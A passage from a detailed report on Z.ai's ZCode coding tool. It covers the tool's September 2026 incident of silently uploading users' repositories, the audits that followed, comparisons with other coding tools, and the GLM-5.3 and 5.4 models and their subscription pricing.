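| Phone and chat | Phone, WeChat, Feishu, Telegram | The same, plus Feishu groups | Phone, Telegram, Discord | Phone, through ChatGPT |
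| Models | GLM; others with own key | GLM; others with own key | Claude; others through settings | OpenAI's; others through settings |

### Fast releases and their faults

Z.ai updated ZCode quickly. The launch page offered version 3.2.2, and the app reached 3.3 within about a week. Releasebot recorded 15 further releases between 17 September and 1 December. Version numbers are a poor guide to how important each release was. Version 4.0.0 came out a day after 3.19.1 and added little besides GLM-5.4. Version 3.18.2, released on 13 November, added far more, including voice input, worktrees, an editor for local web pages and an interface in Japanese, Russian and Korean. Five more languages followed in December, including Spanish and Brazilian Portuguese, so Z.ai was clearly still looking for users abroad.

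Some releases caused trouble. On 12 October, version 3.15.1 introduced a fault that could stop the app from closing during its next update. Z.ai fixed it the next day, but anyone who had installed 3.15.1 might have to force the app to quit. This would interrupt running tasks, a serious problem for a program meant to work unattended for hours. Since November, ZCode has asked users before installing an update.

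The release notes also list several security problems. In October Z.ai fixed a fault that could expose local files on Windows and another that could put sensitive information into connection logs. The built-in browser had been granting websites permissions such as camera access by default. In November Z.ai fixed a way for workflow scripts to escape their sandbox and stopped one session's content from appearing in another.

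Two other faults are more worrying because they could take effect before the developer had given the agent any task. Until 22 November, ZCode could run a project's code to check whether it was an iPhone app. Until 1 December, opening a repository could start external programs through Git filters, which process files automatically. Developers often open projects written by strangers, and permission modes don't protect them if the harness itself runs the code.

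It is unclear from the notes how serious each problem was, how long it had existed or whether anyone had exploited it. The notes also don't show that ZCode was less secure than its rivals, since a company that didn't disclose its fixes would look better by this measure. But some descriptions are very brief. Version 3.14.0 lists a fix for "abnormal uploads in the repository wiki", a function that writes a guide to a project's code. The line appears between new shortcuts and login fixes, and seems to be the only mention in the release notes of ZCode's uploads of users' repositories.

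## September 2026: ZCode is found uploading users' repositories

The developer ferstar, a paying Z.ai customer, discovered ZCode's uploads after running short of disk space. On the evening of 17 September 2026, ferstar was recommending ZCode in a technical chat group. Less than half a day later, while clearing space on a laptop with 256 GB of storage, ferstar noticed that ZCode's data folder took up more than 700 MB, including a single encrypted file of 313 MB. ferstar published the investigation on 18 September, with an English version titled *Inside ZCode* (ferstar, 2026).

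ferstar could tell where the archive had come from by reading a status file next to it. ZCode had scanned a commercial project of 10 GB, skipped the downloaded dependencies and a few other folders, and packed the remaining 345 MB into a full copy. It had then tried to upload the copy 564 times and failed every time. ferstar deleted the archive, but ZCode made a new one within about half an hour, and the failure count rose to 565, according to *比Grok Build、Cursor 都狠？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网).

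The file that started the affair never reached Z.ai. ferstar checked the router's records and found that the file had not left the local network. Caijing (2026, *智谱ZCode“偷传代码”风波*) attributes this to the file's size, which is plausible because Z.ai's server limited the size of each upload.

### From a prompt to Alibaba Cloud

ferstar unpacked the desktop app's code and checked which servers the running program was connected to. In version 3.12.3 the process worked like this:

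1. ZCode loaded its snapshot component at startup, provided the user was logged in. Two events could trigger a snapshot: the user sent a prompt, or ZCode updated its Repo Wiki, the automatic guide to the project.
2. ZCode asked Z.ai's server for permission to upload. The server replied with an identification number, a size limit, temporary credentials for a storage account at Alibaba Cloud, and an encryption key.
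3. ZCode compressed the project into one archive and encrypted it on the user's computer.
4. ZCode sent the archive straight to Alibaba Cloud, which then notified Z.ai's server that it had arrived.

The log of one session contained 62 snapshot events, none of which the user saw in the chat. ZCode's permission modes didn't prevent the snapshots, because the harness made them without any request from the model.

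For the third step, ZCode used a standard method called envelope encryption. It generated a random key, encrypted the archive with it, and then encrypted that key with a public key from Z.ai's server. Decrypting the random key requires the matching private key, which Z.ai never sent to the user's computer, so neither the code's owner nor the ZCode app could open the archive again. ferstar tried every private key on the laptop, and none worked.

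ferstar argued that such a key has only one purpose, to let the server read the code whenever it wants. If ZCode had made the snapshots so that users could restore their own files, the users would have held the key. The point about restoring files is sound. The rest goes a little far, because any service that processes files in the cloud has to be able to read them, and locking the archives to Z.ai's key at least kept Alibaba from reading them. Z.ai clearly had the means to open the archives, but the encryption is no evidence of what it did with them.

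### What the archive contained

ZCode encrypted the archive but left a readable list of its contents, the manifest, on the disk. ferstar analysed a manifest that listed 42,411 files. About 87 percent of the data by size came from the `.git` folder, where Git keeps a project's past versions. The breakdown below combines ferstar's figures with those reported by 虎嗅网 and Stan. The sizes in the last two rows are calculated from the percentages.

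| Content | Size | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Cache of large files (Git LFS) | 196.1 MB | 56.8% |
| Git objects, which hold the committed versions | 102.2 MB | 29.6% |
| Reflog, a local record of past operations | about 0.7 MB | 0.2% |
| Current source code and documents | about 46 MB | 13.4% |

Most of the 87 percent was the cache where Git LFS keeps copies of large files such as images or videos, though reports often treated all of it as history. The commit history made up about 30 percent of the archive, still more than twice as much as the current code.

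Git history is sensitive because it preserves things that developers believe they have deleted. If someone saves a database password in a settings file and removes it the next day, Git keeps the earlier version so that developers can return to it. Anyone with a copy of the `.git` folder can then recover the password in a few seconds. The only real remedy is to change the password, and DoNews advised ZCode's users to search their histories for old keys and replace them.

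The folder can also contain branches a developer never shared with colleagues, the addresses of a company's internal servers, and traces of discarded work. Every commit includes its author's name and email address, so a company's Git history contains personal data about its staff. An agent fixing a discount in an online shop needs almost none of this.

### Two switches that didn't stop the uploads

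ferstar found in the code that ZCode made and uploaded snapshots even when two settings that seemed relevant were off. "Experience optimisation" controlled whether Z.ai could use the data to train models, and "repository snapshot indexing" controlled whether Z.ai's server indexed the snapshots it had received.

The name of the second switch at least revealed that ZCode took snapshots of repositories. A user who turned it off would reasonably have expected the snapshots to stop, but they continued. To stop them, ferstar had to lock the folder through the operating system so that ZCode couldn't write to it.

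ZCode's privacy policy covered text, files and code that users "submit in conversation" but did not mention copies of whole repositories, according to DoNews' *智谱ZCode上传全量代码库，是否合规？* (2026). Z.ai promised not to train on users' data by default, but it could keep that promise and still collect the data.

### How much of this ferstar proved

ferstar's evidence of a successful upload is a much smaller snapshot. It came from a public repository with 538 files, took up about 15 KB after encryption, and had the status "accepted by the server". The upload code was therefore in use, and Z.ai's server did take files from it.

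But 15 KB is about 28 bytes per file, too little for the contents of 538 ordinary files, let alone their history. The snapshot may have contained only recent changes, since ZCode labelled the large archive a "baseline", which suggests that smaller updates followed. So the accepted snapshot shows that uploads worked, but it is weak evidence that Z.ai received a complete project.

ferstar said that Windows users had found the same folders and status files and reproduced the upload mechanism. *程序员亲历智谱ZCode事件* (2026), a commentary on 虎嗅网, also reports that several technical users reproduced the behaviour independently. Z.ai then confirmed that ZCode had uploaded repository data. Together with the manifest, this evidence makes it very likely that some private repositories, especially those under the size limit, reached the server with their history. Nobody outside Z.ai has publicly documented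 how many did.

Some customers say their repositories were among those uploaded. 凤凰网's *400人维权，智谱吞下苦果* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Phoenix, reports that a company representative, called Zhang Nan in the article, said ZCode had packed and uploaded code and server credentials. The company counted nine private repositories and four projects already in use by customers, but the article cautions that the exact extent of the uploads still needs checking.

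The motive can also only be inferred. Caijing points out that real engineering data is valuable for building better coding models, so developers suspected that Z.ai wanted their code for training. Commit histories would suit that purpose well, because they show how programmers change code over time. A cache of large files would be much less useful. The archives seem more likely to be so large because a programmer carelessly packed almost everything in the folder, but that is a guess. Z.ai denies that it ever trained on the data, and no published evidence contradicts this.

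### Z.ai's explanation

Z.ai apologised in a user group at 17:44 on 18 September. It blamed a feature called codebase indexing, which was supposed to create an index on the user's computer for restoring checkpoints, returning to earlier versions and producing the Repo Wiki. Z.ai generated the wiki pages in the cloud, and doing so could upload repository data. The company said it destroyed the data as soon as the page was ready. The feature was on by default at first, so it affected "some users".

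Z.ai said it had already fixed the problem. It promised to open ZCode's source code and bring in outside reviewers, and it gave every user one extra reset of the weekly quota. According to 凤凰网, this was the company's second apology to developers in 2026. In February it had apologised for unclear subscription rules and for how it rolled out GLM-5 to existing customers, and offered some of them refunds.

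The explanation accounts for some of what ferstar found. A cloud server has to read a project to write a guide to it, so it needs the key. But a guide to the current code doesn't require a record of discarded work, a cache of large files or a new snapshot before each prompt, and restoring a checkpoint doesn't require an upload.

DoNews found that Z.ai's documentation now described Repo Wiki as a feature that ignored the `.git` folder and sent only filtered code when needed. That can't be true of the version ferstar examined. In its first statement, Z.ai also didn't say exactly what ZCode had uploaded, why it had included the Git history, which events had triggered the uploads or whether the server could decrypt them.

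### Version 3.14.0 and the end of Repo Wiki

Z.ai released version 3.14.0 on 19 September. ferstar examined it and found that the app still made checkpoints on the user's computer but no longer packed or uploaded them. Z.ai had removed the code for requesting credentials and sending archives. The server address that used to issue the credentials now returned an error, so older versions of ZCode couldn't get the credentials they needed to upload snapshots.

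Z.ai also said it had removed Repo Wiki altogether, and both outside reviewers confirmed this for version 3.14.0. Dragos's November review still lists the function, probably as a leftover from the July version. The release notes may have added to the confusion, since they mention only a fix to the wiki.

### What the two audits covered

On 21 September Z.ai apologised again, thanked the developers who had found the problem and promised rewards for future reports of security flaws. It said that it had not retained the code or used it for training. It had also asked two organisations to check its work: the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under China's industry ministry, and NSFOCUS, a Chinese security company.

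According to Z.ai's summary of the results, which DoNews published, CAICT found no data in zcode-prod, the storage area at Alibaba Cloud. NSFOCUS found that Z.ai had deleted all the files there and the storage area itself. Both found that version 3.14.0 could no longer create and upload snapshots, and NSFOCUS found no other function that could send out a user's files in that way.

The auditors' check of the app agrees with ferstar's, and ferstar had no reason to favor Z.ai, so users can be fairly confident that the uploads have stopped. The check of the storage is much weaker evidence, because Z.ai invited the auditors after it had finished cleaning up, and nobody can tell from an empty storage area how many repositories it once held. Z.ai had the private keys, so it could have decrypted archives and copied the contents to other machines. The published findings don't cover other servers or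 backups.

The auditors' findings also don't establish whether Z.ai had destroyed each upload immediately, as it said on 18 September. The auditors found that the files were gone when they checked, but they would have found the same if Z.ai had kept everything until 18 September and then deleted it.

Stan (2026), in *Z.ai ZCode is open source now, minus its commit history*, reported that Z.ai had promised a full assessment report. According to TechNode's *Zhipu says ZCode removed repository-upload paths after data controversy* (2026), as of 24 September Z.ai had not published the full reports or disclosed whether anyone had accessed or decrypted the archives. It also had not said how many users the uploads affected or which versions of ZCode had made them. Access logs, if Z.ai kept any, could provide much of this information, and customers could use them to check whether Z.ai had received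 their projects.

### The source code, without its history

Z.ai put ZCode's source code on GitHub on 21 September under Apache-2.0, a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute it, including in commercial products. The release covers the desktop app, a browser component and the terminal agent.

ferstar confirmed that the upload code was gone but found only two commits in the repository. Z.ai had published its code without the development history, the very thing that ZCode had been packing up on its users' computers. Companies often leave out the history when they open a project, because old commits can contain passwords and internal names. Still, in this case the history would have shown when Z.ai added the snapshots and perhaps why. It would have told outsiders less about what the old app did, because anyone who has a copy of version 3.12.3 can take it apart as ferstar did.

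According to Caijing, developers also objected to Z.ai keeping a closed version of ZCode alongside the open one and excluding users of the open version from the discounts and free tokens. That may be why Amplifying still called ZCode proprietary in November. Subscribers who want the cheaper quota have to run the closed app, and they can't confirm that it contains the published code just by reading that code. To confirm it, people outside the company would have to be able to build the app themselves and get an identical result.

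On 20 September Z.ai had also announced a "no retention" option for its model service. TechNode reported that customers could apply for it, and that Z.ai would then use the text of a normal model request only to answer it and would not store it. The option doesn't cover files that customers upload for later use or large batches of requests that Z.ai processes over time. Z.ai may also keep data for security reasons or to prevent abuse, and where the law requires it, for 30 days or more.

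This promise is useful, but it covers only what ZCode sends to the model. The snapshots went to Alibaba Cloud by a separate route, so the option would not have stopped them even if it had existed in August.

### Customers demand answers

Nearly 400 developers joined chat groups to press claims against Z.ai. Some wanted their subscription fees back, and others wanted to know whether their code had reached the server. The groups represented a tiny share of a user base that brokers estimated at about two million, but they included companies that were accountable to their own customers.

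One of them, Taiyuan Chengming Technology, makes office software for businesses and counted six affected workspaces, the largest 410 MB. On 20 September it sent Z.ai a formal letter alleging that ZCode had uploaded the company's source code, version history, database passwords, cloud credentials and employees' personal information, and demanding access logs and proof of deletion by 10 October. Chengming had also noticed that some of ZCode's network requests went to a company in Singapore, although Chengming's contract was with Z.ai's Beijing company, so it asked whether its data had left China.

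*智谱被指未经用户允许上传数据 随后致歉并开源ZCode* (Caixin, 2026) reported the next day that Z.ai called Chengming's accusations untrue, but it is unclear which accusations Z.ai meant. Z.ai had already admitted that ZCode uploaded some users' repository data, so it may be disputing whether Chengming's data was included, or details such as passwords and transfers abroad. There is some reason to doubt the largest claim, because if ferstar's archive failed for being too big, a 410 MB workspace may well have failed too, although the server could have set different limits for different users. 虎嗅网 adds that Chengming was only five months old, but we can infer little about the quality of its evidence from its age.

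Another complaint, repeated by Caijing, was that ZCode kept uploading after the apology. But in 虎嗅网's account of the letter, Chengming detected uploads in the early hours of 18 September, and Z.ai apologised that evening. If the account is right, the uploads don't contradict Z.ai's claim to have fixed the problem by the time it apologised, unless Chengming meant the following night.

Some companies stopped using ZCode without waiting for an answer. Caijing reported that the founder of a firm of a dozen or so people banned all employees from using it after the news. The firm wrote 80 percent of its code with AI and had switched from DeepSeek's models to GLM in August. A user at another company wrote that their employer had blocked ZCode and, for a time, the cloud provider that had stored the uploads. Z.ai's shares fell by more than 5 percent during the morning of 21 September but closed 1.8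 percent higher.

DoNews doubted that silently copying whole repositories complied with China's Personal Information Protection Law, which requires companies to explain clearly what they collect and to take no more than they need. The law applies more obviously to the names and email addresses in a Git history than to the code, but the code may be protected separately as a trade secret under Chinese competition law.

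### The same problem at xAI

In July 2026, a security researcher known as cereblab had found that xAI's Grok Build uploaded users' projects to Google Cloud Storage. As with ZCode, the upload included the Git history, from which someone could recover deleted data. According to *智谱ZCode传包风波，那些没回答的事* (2026), another article on 虎嗅网, it also included plain-text passwords and files the user had told the AI not to read. Turning off the setting "improve the model" did not stop the uploads.

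cereblab's evidence was more direct than ferstar's. By recording the network traffic, cereblab could see what xAI's program sent, whereas ferstar had an archive that nobody outside Z.ai could open and a list of what was in it. Caijing reports that xAI's tool uploaded about 27,800 times as much data as the coding task needed. A ratio like that depends heavily on the test, since a small question about a large project will always produce a huge number, but it does show that the upload had little to do with the task.

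ZCode's case differs less from xAI's than 虎嗅网 suggests. 虎嗅网 considers ZCode's worse in some respects, because users couldn't turn the upload off and only the server had the decryption key. But the setting in xAI's tool didn't stop the upload either, and xAI could read the files it received just as Z.ai could. ZCode's encryption mainly made it harder for users to find out what it had uploaded.

The companies also responded similarly. xAI switched off the automatic upload, its owner Elon Musk promised to delete the data, and the company released the tool's source code under Apache 2.0, the licence Z.ai chose in September. Opening the code makes it easier for outsiders to catch a similar function in future, but past users still can't learn from it what happened to their files. Z.ai's case is harder to excuse because xAI's became public in July, and anyone at Z.ai who read about it had good reason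 to check what ZCode was uploading.

### What other coding tools collect

虎嗅网 describes three ways a coding tool can give its model the code it needs. The agent can search the project locally and send the model only the parts that seem relevant, which exposes the least code but may miss a connection between distant files. It can build a searchable index of the whole project. Or it can do all its work on a copy of the project in the cloud, in which case the user knows from the start that the code will be there.

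Cursor uploads every file when it first builds its index of a project. It divides the code into short pieces and converts each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that a search for "discount" can also find a function called "voucher". To keep the index up to date, Cursor calculates a short fingerprint for each file, then combines these into fingerprints for each folder and finally for the whole project. If the project's fingerprint is unchanged, no file has changed. Otherwise, Cursor follows the differences down to the changed files and uploads only those.

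Cursor also has checkpoints, but it keeps them on the user's computer and saves only the files that the agent has changed. Z.ai gave the same function as one reason for its codebase indexing, but Cursor's checkpoints don't require an upload.

The companies differ more in what they may do with code once they have it. Cursor's privacy mode prevents the company from storing code or training on it, but DoNews notes that the mode is off by default. In March 2026 GitHub announced that it would train on Copilot data from free and individual paying users unless they opted out, while business customers were exempt. Anthropic made a similar change for individual users in autumn 2025 and may keep their data for up to five years. Anthropic also did not disclose its check in Claude Code, but the check sent only a small signal, not a copy of the project.

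Many developers dislike these terms, but they can at least read them and opt out before opening a project. That may not be enough at work. DoNews argues that an employee who clicks "agree" on a consumer privacy policy has no authority to give away the employer's trade secrets, so the company has to decide which tools may open its code before anyone installs them.

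## Newer GLM models and the cost of the work by December 2026

Z.ai replaced the main model in ZCode twice in the five months after the worldwide launch, with GLM-5.3 on 14 August and GLM-5.4 on 23 November. It had also switched the GLM Coding Plan from counting prompts to counting credits on 30 July. By December a new subscriber got a better model than in July but a smaller allowance for the money.

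### GLM-5.3: more training on the same base

GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, according to TechNode's *Z.ai launches GLM-5.3 with claimed 50% gain on coding benchmark* (2026). A base model comes from the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. For GLM-5.3, Z.ai did more post-training, the later stage in which the model practises tasks such as fixing bugs. Models of the same size and design cost about the same to run per token, and Z.ai kept GLM-5.2's prices of $1.40 per million tokens of fresh input, $0.26 for cached input and $4.40 for output.

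GLM-5.3 completed 34.5 percent of the tasks in Z.ai Code Bench, up from 23.4 percent for GLM-5.2, according to Verdent, a maker of coding tools. That is a relative gain of 47 percent, which TechNode's headline gave as 50 percent. The test is private, so nobody outside Z.ai can repeat it. GLM-5.3 also used fewer output tokens per task, about 75,000 compared with 96,000 for GLM-5.2.

Z.ai said GLM-5.3 was approaching Claude Fable 5 in coding and agent work, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Z.AI Unveils GLM-5.3*. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Fable 5 still completed 39.5 percent of Code Bench tasks with only 57,000 output tokens each. Claude Opus 4.8 completed fewer tasks than GLM-5.3 and used more tokens, at 29.5 percent and 120,000 tokens per task.

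Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, covers many more tests. These are some of the results:

| Test | GLM-5.3 | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line work) | 88.2 | 81.0 | 85.0 | 88.0 | 88.8 |
| DeepSWE (new programming tasks) | 66.9 | 46.2 | 58.0 | 69.7 | 72.7 |
| Toolathlon Verified (tool use) | 73.0 | 59.9 | 76.2 | 74.7 | 74.9 |
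| AutomationBench | 48.2 | 26.2 | 41.0 | 46.2 | 45.8 |
| CyberGym (finding security flaws) | 84.5 | 77.2 | 78.1 | 83.8 | 83.6 |

The seven-point gain on Terminal-Bench slightly overstates the improvement, because Z.ai ran GLM-5.3 in Claude Code, whereas the 81.0 for GLM-5.2 came from the neutral harness Terminus-2. GLM-5.2 scored 82.7 in Claude Code, so the gain in the same harness is 5.5 points. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored slightly higher than GLM-5.3 on both Terminal-Bench 2.1 and DeepSWE, although Z.ai calls GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for coding.

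Six weeks after launching ZCode as the official harness for its models, Z.ai used Claude Code for eight of the tests on the card and reported no result from ZCode. It may have chosen Claude Code because other companies know it and can repeat the runs. But the card leaves out the result buyers would most like to see, which is how well GLM-5.3 works in the program Z.ai tuned for it.

The best outside evidence of GLM-5.3's ability is the public DeepSWE leaderboard, which Verdent reports lists it at 69 percent, plus or minus three points, and GLM-5.2 at 44 percent. Z.ai's own figure for GLM-5.3 was two points lower, so the company didn't exaggerate this result. A 25-point gain is large without a new base model, and DeepSWE is the test that best resembles short requests about unfamiliar code.

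GLM-5.3 did less well on general knowledge. It scored 42.3 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, and 34 percent on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall. More post-training on programming tasks would probably not raise either score much.

SemiAnalysis notes that GLM-5.3 still accepts only text and always reasons before it answers. Developers could switch reasoning off in GLM-5.2 but can only turn it down in GLM-5.3, so even a trivial question uses some reasoning tokens.

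### Weights that arrive later each time

Z.ai released GLM-5.2's weights three days after the model. It held back GLM-5.3's for two weeks for a further safety evaluation, because the model had become much better at attacking software. On ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.3 solved 130 of 869 tasks and GLM-5.2 solved 39, with up to six hours of running time per task. The best rival in Z.ai's table solved 293, so GLM-5.3 was far from the most dangerous model available. But the top rivals don't have open weights, so their makers can block a customer who misuses them, while Z.ai can't recall weights that people have downloaded.

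Z.ai has promised to release GLM-5.4's weights after "necessary safety hardening" but has given no date. The delay affects price as well as safety, because no other company can host the model until the weights come out, and anyone who wants to use it depends on Z.ai.

### GLM-5.4: 28 layers that run twice

GLM-5.4 has about 750 billion parameters. It keeps the one-million-token context window and adds image input (TechNode, *Zhipu rolls out GLM-5.4 with vision and million-token context*, 2026). It also processes text differently, which is a more unusual change.

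A language model normally passes each token through all its layers once. Maier (2026) explains in *GLM-5.4 Runs Its Middle Layers Twice* that GLM-5.4 runs its first 26 layers once, the next 28 twice and the last 24 once. Z.ai calls this design a Loop Transformer. The second pass uses the same parameters as the first, so the model does more computation per token without needing more memory for its weights. Each token now goes through the equivalent of 106 layers instead of 78, which is 36 percent more computation if all layers require about the same amount.

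Researchers have known since 2018 that layers can share weights in this way. The difficulty is that models trained as loops from the start have tended to do worse than ordinary ones with the same training budget. Z.ai therefore took the finished base model of GLM-5, from February, and converted it by training it further. It had to solve three problems:

1. When the second pass simply overwrote the results of the first, the numbers inside the model grew from pass to pass, and the later layers received values unlike any they had seen in training. Z.ai added a gate, which decides for each token and each pass how much of the new result to keep.
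2. A second pass would normally need its own copy of the model's working memory of earlier tokens, which would double the memory for a long session. In GLM-5.4 the second pass reuses the first pass's memory and adds only a small window, 128 tokens long.
3. For each token, the model selects which earlier tokens to attend to. The second pass reuses the selection from the first, which Z.ai says works almost as well as selecting again.

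Z.ai claims that the result matches models with two to three trillion parameters. The only controlled evidence comes from a much smaller model, with 30 billion parameters. Z.ai trained it with and without the loop and found that the loop raised its score on AIME25, a mathematics competition, from 19.2 to 30.4 percent, and on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 47.6 to 56.3. Scores on tests of general knowledge and instruction following each rose by just over three points. The looped version also wrote 2 to 15 percent fewer tokens.

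Z.ai used about 10 percent more computing power to train the looped version, so some of the gain may come from that. None of the five tests Z.ai reported was a coding benchmark. An improvement in a model that starts at 19 percent on AIME25 is also a poor guide to results in one 25 times larger.

Z.ai published no benchmark scores when it launched GLM-5.4. Maier found that Z.ai's developer documentation includes a comparison with GLM-5.3, in which GLM-5.4 won 51.1 percent of the time, lost 23.1 percent and otherwise tied. Leaving out ties, it won about 69 percent. But Z.ai didn't say what the tasks were, how many there were or who judged them.

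Early users of GLM-5.4 mostly noticed how long it thinks. Z.ai admits that the model tends towards "marathon thinking", long stretches of checking and correcting itself, but says this makes it more accurate. In coding tests that Maier cites from TechRepublic, it took about four times as long as a competing model at the highest reasoning effort. 钛媒体's *实测智谱GLM5.4｜雷霆大思考*, a hands-on test by a heavy user of GLM-5.3-Flash, likewise says in its headline that the model thinks a lot and is slow to get work done. In *GLM-5.4*, Willison (2026) had it draw the usual pelican on a bicycle and found the result no better than GLM-5.3's, with a frame that didn't look as if it could steer.

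The model's generation speed isn't the problem. Z.ai says it produces up to 200 tokens per second at quiet times and 70 to 80 when its servers are busy. At those rates, a task with 75,000 output tokens would take a little over six minutes at the top speed and about 17 at busy times, not counting the time the agent spends running tests.

GLM-5.4 probably also costs Z.ai more to run than GLM-5.3, because it needs 36 percent more computation per token. Even if its answers were 15 percent shorter, as in the best case with the small model, that would not make up for the difference.

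### How far behind the leaders

Anthropic's leading models are now Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2, and OpenAI's is GPT-6.2. How GLM compares with them is uncertain, because Z.ai's table for GLM-5.3 only includes models up to the previous generation. In August GLM-5.3 was roughly level with Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on Terminal-Bench 2.1, where all the strong models now score close to 88. On the harder Terminal-Bench 3.0 it scored 28.3 percent, compared with 34.6 for the best model in the table, and on DeepSWE it was three points behind Fable 5 and six behind Sol. Anthropic and OpenAI have since replaced those models, so GLM-5.3 is presumably further behind now.

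GLM-5.4 was supposed to close the gap, and it may have. But on 25 November, 송 (2026), citing The Decoder, reported in *즈푸 GLM-5.4, 7,500억 파라미터로 2조~3조급 성능 주장…수치는 30B 모델뿐* that neither Artificial Analysis nor any similar organisation had tested it. Anyone could try the model in Z.ai's chat, but large automated tests were harder to run because Z.ai had not yet offered it through its regular API, which charges by the token. Willison had to buy a Coding Plan to use the model from other software. Z.ai said it would start selling GLM-5.4 by the token after a security assessment, but it had not announced a price.

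### From prompts to credits

Under the old rules, a Lite subscriber got about 80 prompts every five hours and 400 a week. A question about one function counted as one prompt, and so did a request to rebuild half the project, although the rebuild might use a hundred times as many tokens.

The credit system charges for tokens instead. For GLM-5.3, Z.ai's guide, *Overview*, sets the price of a request in credits at

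(6.9 × fresh input + 1.7 × cached input + 24 × output) / 10,000

with all three amounts in tokens. The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash costs about a third as much, with weights of 2.3, 0.56 and 8. A web search through Z.ai's own tool costs 1.2 credits. In his November review, Dragos lists the same weights and limits. Both predate GLM-5.4, so these weights may not apply to the new model.

Each plan has two limits:

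| Plan | Credits per five hours | Credits per week | Compared with Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lite | 2,000 | 10,000 | 1× |
| Pro | 12,000 | 60,000 | 6× |
| Max | 28,000 | 140,000 | 14× |

The five-hour limit spreads the load on Z.ai's chips, and the weekly limit caps total use. The week's credits cover five full five-hour allowances, so a Lite subscriber who keeps an agent running from Monday morning could run out in the early hours of Tuesday.

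Everything costs half the standard rate outside peak hours. Peak hours are still weekday afternoons in China, which are mornings in Europe, and they take up only 20 of the 168 hours in a week. In practice, the half rate is the normal price and the standard rate works as a surcharge for peak hours.

When the credits run out, the plan stops working until the next reset, and Z.ai doesn't charge for extra use. Since 16 October, Z.ai has kept separate keys for the plan and for paying by the token. Dragos warns that a developer who enters the wrong one in ZCode pays per-token prices while the plan's credits go unused. Subscriptions are non-refundable.

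Z.ai moves subscribers to new models without giving them a choice. Anyone who requests GLM-5.1 or GLM-5.2 gets GLM-5.3, so a team that had adjusted its instructions to an older model could not keep using that model on the subscription plan.

### One task in credits and in dollars

Take a medium-sized job, such as adding a returns page to the online shop from the first section. Suppose the agent sends 2 million input tokens over the whole session, 95 percent of them cached, and writes 20,000 tokens.

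| | Tokens | Credits at peak | Price by the token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh input | 100,000 | 69 | $0.14 |
| Cached input | 1,900,000 | 323 | $0.49 |
| Output | 20,000 | 48 | $0.09 |
| Total | 2,020,000 | 440 | $0.72 |

Off-peak, the task uses 220 credits. Lite's weekly allowance covers 22 such tasks at peak or 45 off-peak, and its five-hour limit covers four at peak or nine off-peak. With GLM-5.3-Flash, the same token counts would use 73 credits off-peak, so the weekly allowance would cover 137 tasks, though a weaker model might need more attempts. ZCode now uses the smaller model for GLM-5.4's subagents by default, probably because of this saving.

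Cached input makes up nearly three quarters of the credits. Z.ai charges subscribers 25 percent of the fresh input rate for it in credits, but charges customers who pay by the token 19 percent in dollars. Agents re-read far more than they write, so this small difference noticeably reduces the value of a subscription.

It also gives subscribers a reason to keep sessions short, which they had little reason to do under the old rules. The invented fifty-request session from the first section, with 3.45 million tokens, would use about 648 credits at peak, even if all its new text counted as input. Two sessions of 25 requests each would use about 445 in total, because each starts with a short history. If the job doesn't split cleanly, the agent will use up some of that saving finding its way around the project again.

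### Testing the 92 percent

Z.ai says that subscribers who fully use the off-peak discount can save up to 92 percent compared with paying by the token for GLM-5.3. This claim can be checked using the rate in the example, where 440 credits buy $0.72 worth of tokens. At that rate, Lite's 10,000 weekly credits are worth $16.40 at peak and $32.80 off-peak, or $71 and $142 over an average month, for a fee of $18. The table shows the same calculation for all three plans, using the monthly list prices from July for Pro and Max.

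| Plan | Monthly fee | Worth, all at peak | Worth, all off-peak | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lite | $18 | $71 | $142 | 75–87% |
| Pro | $72 | $427 | $853 | 83–92% |
| Max | $160 | $995 | $1,991 | 84–92% |

So the claim is accurate for Pro and Max, though Lite falls slightly short on a monthly subscription. An annual subscription would raise all three figures, since in July HyScaler found 30 percent discounts for a full year.

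A subscriber has to use every credit to get the advertised saving. For a Max subscriber working off-peak, that means running about 636 of these tasks a week, or 91 a day. Someone running several agents overnight might manage it, but most people won't. Lite becomes cheaper than paying by the token at 25 tasks a month, Pro at 100 and Max at 222. A developer who runs two such tasks every working day would pay about $31 a month by the token and $18 for Lite. That 42 percent saving is still a good deal, but it's less than half the advertised figure.

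Z.ai's *Plan Update Announcement* estimates that the old allowance was worth 15 to 30 times the fee. The new plan's best-case saving of 92 percent makes its allowance worth 12.5 times the fee. HyScaler's July article quotes Z.ai as offering "tens of billions of tokens" a month for about 1 percent of its normal prices. By Z.ai's estimates, a Max subscriber who works only off-peak, with nearly all input cached, can now use at most a little over 6 billion tokens a month with GLM-5.3, or about 19 billion with the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash.

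Z.ai presented the change as a move toward transparency, and the new rules are clearer because subscribers can now estimate a task's cost in advance. But Z.ai also replaced an estimated limit with a smaller, exact one while it was still short of chips. Subscribers who already had the plan that Z.ai stopped selling on 30 July could renew it, and they had good reason to.

The fee also rose in China. Lite cost 49 yuan (about $7) a month in June, according to the price list on token-plan.pages.dev. 凤凰网科技's *智谱GLM Coding Plan订阅回归* (2026) reported that it returned to general sale on 31 July at 118 yuan (about $17.50), with 20 percent off quarterly subscriptions and 30 percent off annual ones until 15 August. The relaunch raised the Chinese price from less than half the international price to almost the same.

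When Z.ai released GLM-5.4, it raised the model's allowance to 1.5 times the normal amount for teams and for subscribers on the old and new plans, according to 第一财经's *智谱：GLM-5.4向GLM Coding Plan全量用户开放* (2026). If GLM-5.4 has the same credit weights as GLM-5.3, the task in the example would use about 147 credits off-peak. That would be generous for a model that needs more computation, though Z.ai could easily withdraw it later.

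### What the rivals charge

Z.ai's cheapest plan now costs about as much as its competitors'. Except for Z.ai's, the prices below are from June and July 2026 and come from HyScaler and Lushbinary, a software company. The last column counts the changes to each company's plans between 2 August and 20 September listed in the *Changelog* (2026) of TokenPlans, a site that tracks coding subscriptions. TokenPlans sorts the changes by whether they help or hurt customers.

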